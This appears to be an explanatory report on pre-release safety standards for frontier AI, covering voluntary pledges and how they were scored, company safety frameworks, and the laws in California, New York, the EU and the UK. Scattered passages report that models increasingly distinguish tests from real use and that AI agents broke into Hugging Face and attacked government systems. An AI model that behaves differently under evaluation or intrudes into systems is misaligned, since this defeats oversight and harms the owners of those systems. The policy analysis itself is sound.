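# Mandatory safety standards for advanced AI before release, and how voluntary standards become binding

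## What a pre-release safety standard is and when it binds

A pre-release safety standard for AI sets out what a developer must do, or what its model must achieve, before the model goes into use. Governments, expert bodies and the developers themselves have been writing such standards since 2023, mostly for the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems. Some are voluntary promises that a company can drop at any time, while breaking others can lead to a fine. Some proposals would also let a public authority stop a release.

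Trade lawyers and road-safety regulators use the word "standard" in opposite senses. Under the World Trade Organization's definitions, reprinted in the American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), a standard is a document that a recognised body has approved and that nobody is obliged to follow. A compulsory text is called a "technical regulation". In American car law, by contrast, a "safety standard" is compulsory. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, describes its standards as the minimum performance that a vehicle must attain. Broadly enough to cover both uses, a safety standard is a written statement of what counts as safe enough. It binds when a law, a regulation or a contract obliges someone to meet it. A pre-release requirement is a condition that a developer must meet before deployment, which means putting the model to use, either with outside customers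 or inside the company.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Because the frontier moves, every text has to decide where to draw the line. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold. Legislators tend to prefer a numerical threshold. California's frontier AI law, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeds 10^26. With a numerical threshold, a company can work out in advance whether the law covers it. A definition by capability tracks the danger more closely but leaves more room for argument about which companies are covered.

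The rules aim mainly at three dangers. The first is cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company released only to a restricted group in April 2026, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The second is help with biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion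 in property damage, in a single incident.

### Three questions about any rule

People debating AI regulation often conflate what a standard requires, who checks compliance, and what happens to a developer that fails. "Mandatory testing", for example, can mean that a developer must run tests, that it must publish the results, or that its model must pass. The tester can be the developer, a private firm or the state. The consequences of a bad result can range from none to a ban on release.

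A safety standard can be mandatory without requiring a regulator's approval before sale. American vehicle standards are compulsory, but manufacturers certify their own products. NHTSA does not issue approvals, but it has run a programme since 1968 that tests for compliance. In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The two systems differ much more in who checks compliance and when than in whether the rules are binding.

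New York's frontier AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, so a developer could meet this requirement even if its model were dangerous. The safety duties are in other clauses, and breaching them leads to fines rather than a bar on release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

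### Degrees of legal force

The weakest instrument is a public pledge. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, for instance, 16 developers pledged to publish safety frameworks, which are written policies on the capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards each capability triggers. A company that breaks its pledge damages its reputation, but the pledge itself carries no penalty.

A signed agreement adds a second party and specific terms. CSIS reports that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before public release. These developers chose to sign, and a rival that doesn't sign has no obligation to let the government evaluate its models.

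Legal compulsion begins with a duty to disclose, which requires developers only to provide information. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can meet this duty even if the results are alarming.

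The next type of requirement is a duty to follow one's own policy. California and New York both require large developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. In New York, a company that breaches its own framework is subject to the fines described above. The company still picks the thresholds. According to an analysis written for the California State Assembly while SB 53 was before the legislature, the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans.

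When developers have a duty to meet an outside standard, someone else sets the requirements, as NHTSA does for cars. AI developers face few such duties so far. The EU AI Act comes closer than the laws of California and New York because it requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against attack. But CSIS points out that the Act words these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Legislators have other ways to give a technical document legal force, such as naming it in a regulation.

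Licensing is the strongest form because release is unlawful until an authority approves it. Prescription drugs work this way, and OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. A manufacturer that needs a licence has to make its case before release, and the product stays off the market if the authority does nothing. Under an outside standard that manufacturers certify they meet, the regulator has to find any fault afterwards.

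A standard with more legal force isn't necessarily stricter. The version of Meta's voluntary framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise bars the company from releasing any model it rates as high risk and requires it to stop developing any model it rates as critical risk. California's disclosure duty requires nothing as strict, but no one outside Meta can hold the company to its framework.

### Why release is the checkpoint

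In aviation and medicine, the main safety check comes just before the public is exposed to a new product. An aircraft manufacturer shows through analysis, ground tests and test flights that a new design meets published airworthiness rules, and airlines can carry passengers in it only after the aviation authority certifies it. A drug company tests a new drug in the laboratory and then on progressively larger groups of people. It submits the results to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the drug can be sold.

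This logic applies fairly well to AI. Before release, only the developer holds the model and can easily change or shelve it. After release, other businesses build on it, and a late fix disrupts them. The developer also knows more than outsiders about the safety problems that came up in development and how the model scored on internal tests. Needing permission to release gives it a reason to share that evidence. *Certified Safe* (2024), an earlier proposal that borrows from FDA drug approval, makes this argument and adds that frontier developers all build models in much the same stages, so a regulator could attach its checkpoints to existing steps.

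Qiao and colleagues would use the checkpoint more selectively. They want tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. For harms that are frequent and spread quickly, they prioritize prompt response and containment. This division seems sensible, because a checkpoint is burdensome and works best against harms that can't be undone.

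The comparison with aircraft and drugs is limited, partly because AI developers constantly retrain, adjust and re-equip their models. A certified drug keeps the same molecule, and an aircraft manufacturer needs fresh approval for a significant design change. Even small changes to a model can matter. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same as the originals on standard benchmarks. A regulator who reran those benchmarks would have missed the increase in errors. SB 53 extends its reporting duty to "substantially modified" models, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

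A model can also do harm before release, because a developer can use it for its own coding and research months before any customer sees it. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. California's definition of "deploy" covers only making a model available to third parties, so a check required before deployment misses internal use. The legislature partly filled this gap by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. This requirement informs officials but doesn't let them decide whether the internal use begins.

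Authorities can ground an aircraft type or pull a drug from pharmacies, but they can't fully recall an AI model once its developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Anyone can download such a model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which will stop casual users but not people who have already saved one. A safety rule can therefore do little for these open-weight models after release. If customers can reach a model only through the developer's own servers, the developer can still patch it or switch it off, so the case for relying so heavily on a single pre-release decision is weaker.

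### The case for binding rules and the case for waiting

The main argument for making safety standards mandatory is that competition discourages testing. Suppose two companies each have a model ready and could spend another three months testing it. Neither gains an advantage if both wait, but if only one waits, the other signs up its customers in the meantime. So each has a reason to skip the extra testing whatever its rival does, even if both would prefer that everyone tested. This incentive is stronger because the company pays for the delay, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. If a rule requires both companies to test, neither loses customers to the other by doing so.

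The strength of this argument depends on market conditions. Bengio and colleagues say only that cautious firms "may" face a disadvantage, and several developers added safeguards in 2025, which shows that competition does not eliminate all voluntary spending on safety. The rule also has to cover the relevant competitors. If a competitor in another country can ignore it, the careful company faces the same disadvantage as before. Governments competing with one another are also tempted to put competitiveness ahead of safety.

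The main argument against an early rule is that it may write the wrong test into law. Legislation takes years to draft and pass, while the best models improve from month to month. For example, training compute looked like a reasonable proxy for capability when legislators adopted it, but developers now also get large gains by letting a model use more computation while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not count. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

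The tests are also unreliable. Aviation and nuclear regulators can use explicit numerical limits on risk, but most AI companies' safety frameworks contain none, and computer scientists cannot yet give a quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so passing a test may reveal little about how a model will behave after release. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma": acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm.

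These arguments conflict less than their advocates tend to suggest, because one is about whether everyone should be bound and the other is about what they should be bound to. One compromise is a duty to disclose, or to follow one's own policy, which binds every covered company without fixing a test in statute. This may help explain why, as CSIS found, the heaviest proposals in American states have failed while laws that mirror existing industry practice have passed. But a developer with a lax policy can comply in full and still release sooner than a careful rival, so much of the competition problem remains. Solving it requires an outside standard with a test that people trust.

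To create a binding pre-release standard, officials first judge what voluntary commitments have achieved, then prepare a policy, usually through white papers and expert reports. They decide which developers and models to cover and write a requirement that a model can pass or fail. They then give the requirement legal force, through either consensus standards or companies' own policies, and choose who tests models and who may block a release. The finished rule must then withstand challenges in the courts and the legislature.

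## What voluntary commitments have delivered

Voluntary promises can change what a company does even though no law enforces them, and AI developers have been making them for long enough to check the results. Their effect depends largely on whether they are specific, whether outsiders can see what the company did, whether anyone outside checks, and whether the company can rewrite them alone. For example, a company can clearly break a promise to test every major model for biological risks before release, but it can hardly fail to keep a promise to advance safety research.

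A company may face no consequences for breaking even a specific, public promise. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats an organisation as accountable only if others can observe its conduct, make it justify itself before a competent body, and have that body impose consequences. The paper's comparison of six ways of governing AI rests on one analyst's ratings. Rost rated the FDA's regime for AI medical devices strong on all three counts, partly because the agency can recall a product, and judged voluntary commitments by AI companies to have the weakest institutional design of the six.

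### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), share information about dangers with governments and each other, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. The other four commitments were to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

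The signatories said they intended to keep these promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force. But *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor them. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the frontier could sign it and have no obligations for its next release. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

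The commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to a pre-release requirement. The 16 signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company may also change its approach as the science develops if it publishes its reasons.

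*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks as of December 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, March 2026) gives the same total. Ten months after their deadline, only ten of the 16 original Seoul signatories were on METR's list. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were missing. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in July 2026.

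The twelve documents also vary considerably. METR found that nine include conditions for halting deployment, but only seven include a commitment to test for a model's full capabilities, so that the results don't understate the danger. Cohere signed the Seoul pledge not to deploy a model above its risk thresholds, yet METR found no conditions for halting deployment in Cohere's framework.

### Scoring the White House commitments

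Wang and colleagues were the first to check comprehensively whether companies kept their 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. For red-teaming, the indicators were whether the company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the tests cover all the risks on the White House's list.

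The researchers searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September.

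That gap should not be credited to the pledge itself. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies had partly pledged to do what they were already doing. The study has no baseline from before July 2023, so it can't show how much any company changed.

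The averages for the eight commitments differ even more widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

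The top score is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and generally received full marks by default, although the eight that did make such models still averaged 84%. On public reporting, all 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models, but only five published safety evaluations.

The red-teaming result matters most for pre-release standards. Seven of the 16 companies documented internal red-teaming of their models, and only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests across all the listed risks. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

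Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the tables. If Palantir's score is zero, eleven companies published nothing that earned a point.

A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it disclosed nothing. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some zeros also went to firms that largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. On the other hand, the researchers scored vague promises leniently. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection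 of child sexual exploitation.

So the scores are a poor guide to how safely each company behaves, but better evidence of how well the commitments were designed. More than a year after signing, the public still couldn't tell whether companies had kept most of their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as compliance, fit each company's role, and require regular public reports.

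### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers safety practice in general. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling much more capable systems.

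The reviewers' comments on safety frameworks are more useful than their grades. They found that several companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, but these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to deploy.

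Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral took the bottom four places, but none of them answered the institute's survey, so the index can't fully distinguish poor practices from missing answers.

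### How companies rewrote their own frameworks

The reviewers also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic's changes are the easiest to trace because it keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online with a log of changes.

Anthropic had committed to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

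Another change narrowed a security standard. The March version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 protections to guard model weights against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The 14 May version no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider or any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. It may well be right, but it narrowed the standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, and it needed no outsider's consent.

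The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had publicly promised, most recently in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model until its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 (2026) moved many of the stricter safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors can show strong safety measures.

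Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while its competitors went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons in its announcement: its tests often couldn't determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it might not be able to meet the highest security standards without help from governments.

The old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, note that a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. They also describe a problem that Anthropic raised. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

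Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later viewed it more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some models it uses only internally. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the added openness, and they note that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work.

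The revision was unusually good as disclosure but less reassuring as a commitment, because Anthropic rewrote its central promise before that promise had ever forced it to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, the fifth version in under five months. Version 3.0 concedes that third parties should probably govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

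### The White House accord of September 2026

The US government next introduced another set of voluntary commitments, after a series of cybersecurity incidents that included OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted AI executives and published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it.

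The companies made four commitments:

- to adopt internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as intended;
- to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking or entering systems they shouldn't;
- to submit to independent outside assessment;
- to have an independent committee of the board review progress.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House announced no way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

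The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day.

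These promises are easier to check than those of 2023 because they have dates. Each company has promised to hire an auditor by New Year's Eve, for example. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that misses a date faces no penalty, and each company hires its own auditor and adopts its own minimum standards. None of the five milestones concerns the release of a model, so a company could meet them all and still release one that its auditor considered dangerous.

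Opinion on the accord is divided roughly as it is in the wider debate. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, though it leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories include the three developers that the index ranked highest.

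### What voluntary action did well

Voluntary commitments have been much quicker than legislation. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, more than two years before California enacted SB 53. Voluntary commitments also let companies try different methods without organising everything around legal risk, and apply one approach across countries with different laws.

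Anthropic's early voluntary safety policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months' worth of improvements to a model. The company found that this pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well, and in October 2024 it changed the interval to six months. The correction would probably have taken much longer if a statute had set the interval.

The policies also changed what companies built. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers, which screen users' questions and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies introduced comparable filters. This evidence is partly Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, but the spread of frameworks to a dozen developers is documented.

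The most lasting result of voluntary commitments may be their influence on legislation. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for frontier models. METR's side-by-side comparison of the texts shows the resemblance. Since 2023, companies had been writing down capability thresholds and the safeguards each would trigger. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess such thresholds, and the EU's code of practice calls for measurable risk tiers.

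Legislators adopted the form of these documents more readily than they set requirements for the content. In July 2026 ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, complained in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

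## How white papers and expert reports lead to law

Before anyone drafts a law, a government or expert group often sets out its policy in a white paper. The paper describes the problem, lists ways of dealing with it, identifies the preferred ones and usually invites comments by a fixed date. A white paper creates no legal duty, so companies can ignore it, and the government that published it can change its mind. But dropping a published plan damages ministers politically, and the officials who later draft a bill tend to start from the paper's categories. An expert report also describes a problem and possible responses, but it commits only the experts until a politician takes it up.

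The EU, the UK and California have all tried to turn white papers or expert reports into rules for AI. The EU took more than four years to go from white paper to statute. California enacted a law about three months after its experts published their report. The UK still has no statute on frontier models, nearly four years after its white paper.

### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen promised in 2019 to put forward AI legislation within her first 100 days as president of the European Commission. Within that time, in February 2020, the Commission instead published a consultation document, *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It was meant to "set out policy options" for encouraging the use of AI while addressing its risks, according to a summary by the German think tank cep, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

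The Commission's central idea was to regulate uses of AI according to their risk. An application would count as high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use were risky, so a hospital's appointment software would normally not qualify. Developers of high-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. They would also need a "prior conformity assessment", which checks that a product meets the requirements before it goes on sale. The legal news site Mondaq describes this assessment as a familiar part of EU product law. It could include testing the algorithms and data sets, according to *Europe initiates AI regulation introducing the principle of trustworthy AI* (2020) on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Makers of lower-risk products could seek a voluntary label and market them as "trustworthy".

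The Commission extended its deadline for comments to 14 June 2020. *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* (2020), from the Dublin think tank IIEA, objected that the Commission offered no way to judge systems whose decisions may unavoidably harm someone, such as those making emergency decisions in health care. Without a way to judge such systems, risky sectors might be slow to adopt AI that was safer than the people it replaced.

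The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act kept the high-risk category proposed in 2020, along with most of the requirements and the check before sale, though many developers may carry out that check themselves. Legislators replaced the two-part definition of high risk with lists of products and uses, and voluntary codes of conduct replaced the voluntary label. The Commission also added bans on some practices.

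Neither the white paper nor the 2021 proposal contained rules for general-purpose models. The scheme sorted AI by its use, and a model that can write code, answer medical questions and draft contracts has no single use. The member states put provisions on general-purpose AI into their version in December 2022. The European Parliament added fuller duties in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the gap obvious, and negotiators settled the final text in December 2023. So neither the original consultation nor the Commission's study of costs covered the duties that matter most to frontier developers. That may be one reason those duties are so broadly worded.

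### The United Kingdom

In March 2023 the UK's Conservative government published a white paper that set out five principles for AI (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress) and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It did not put the principles into statute, because ministers feared that hasty legislation would hold back innovation. By February 2024 they had shifted a little, accepting in their consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that every country would eventually need to legislate, once people understood the risks better.

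Labour, which won the 2024 election, went further in its manifesto and promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. But in December 2025 the technology minister told lawmakers that she did not expect a broad AI bill in the next session, according to Hersey's *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's planned laws, contained no such bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) counts 37 bills in the speech, one of which would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could test new products, including AI.

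Pressure to legislate grew that autumn, after reports that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government systems in several countries. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said only that he was still considering the full range of interventions (Narayan, 2026). Soon afterwards he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban. Neither copyright law nor the shortage of energy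 and data centres would stop a British hospital or bank from using a dangerous model built in California.

Narayan sounded more open to a statute in his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt deployment or to demand safety evidence before release. It also pointed out that the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation.

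The prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded to the risks mainly through diplomacy and announced no bill on frontier AI. On 30 November he called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which independent experts could check that developers were managing risks. For now, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

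Labour had still not kept its promise on 7 December 2026, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a national law. He told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The worry is reasonable, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and could release their models elsewhere first. But Britain already depended on foreign developers when Labour made the promise, and the committee recommended legislation despite acknowledging that dependence.

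### California

California's legislature passed SB 1047 before it had an expert report to draw on. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to keep the ability to shut them down, undergo outside audits, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and announced that a group of experts would help the state develop evidence-based rules. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who headed the Carnegie Endowment think tank.

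The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and issued *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report neither endorsed nor opposed any bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. It dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added transparency requirements drawn from the report, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

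Several of the report's recommendations appear in SB 53. The experts wanted developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and the law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The experts also proposed a system for reporting harmful events, like the one for aviation accidents, and developers must now report critical safety incidents to the state. The legislature was more cautious about whistleblowers. The report discussed protecting contractors as well as employees, but the law's main protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents.

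The recommendation for outside scrutiny was weakened the most before it became law. The group considered companies' own assessments insufficient and wanted third parties to evaluate models. Wiener's July text would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before the final vote. On outside evaluation, the law requires developers only to disclose any use of outside evaluators, and they may report that they used none.

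The report probably helped because Newsom, the politician most likely to block a new bill, had commissioned it and would have found it awkward to veto a text that followed his own experts' advice. The legislature also dropped the hardest part of SB 1047, the duty to withhold a dangerous model, so the new law needed much less agreement about how to measure danger.

### A plan from 2023

Many of these ideas appear in an earlier paper, *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, which Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues published in July 2023, four months after the UK's white paper. The 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that ordinary regulation is difficult for frontier models because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed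 models, and the capabilities spread quickly to other people.

They proposed three building blocks. Experts would first develop safety standards through a process that could keep up with the technology. Developers would then have to register with the government and report on their work, so that regulators would know what to expect. Finally, some mechanism would make companies comply. They considered options from penalties imposed by a supervisory authority to requiring a licence to deploy or even develop a frontier model. For the initial standards, they suggested risk assessments before deployment, outside scrutiny, deployment decisions based on the results, and monitoring after release.

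Legislators have made the most progress on disclosure, which SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require. Neither law includes an outside safety standard, and the two most prominent proposals of 2026 are different attempts to supply one.

### Proposals from two laboratory leaders

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He explains that Anthropic had earlier favoured transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and that he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for the same reason. He suggests that a company following a rigid list of requirements could easily devote 95% of its compliance effort to items that turn out to matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of what Anthropic's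 Mythos model could do in cyberattacks.

Amodei compares the proposed system to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Any model above a threshold of training compute would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. It could not use this power for other purposes, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay.

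In July, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes an AI body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The AI body would have independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board, and industry would probably provide most of its funding. It would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models and revise its tests perhaps every quarter. Models below the benchmarks would be exempt.

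At first, laboratories would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its assessment method worked, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

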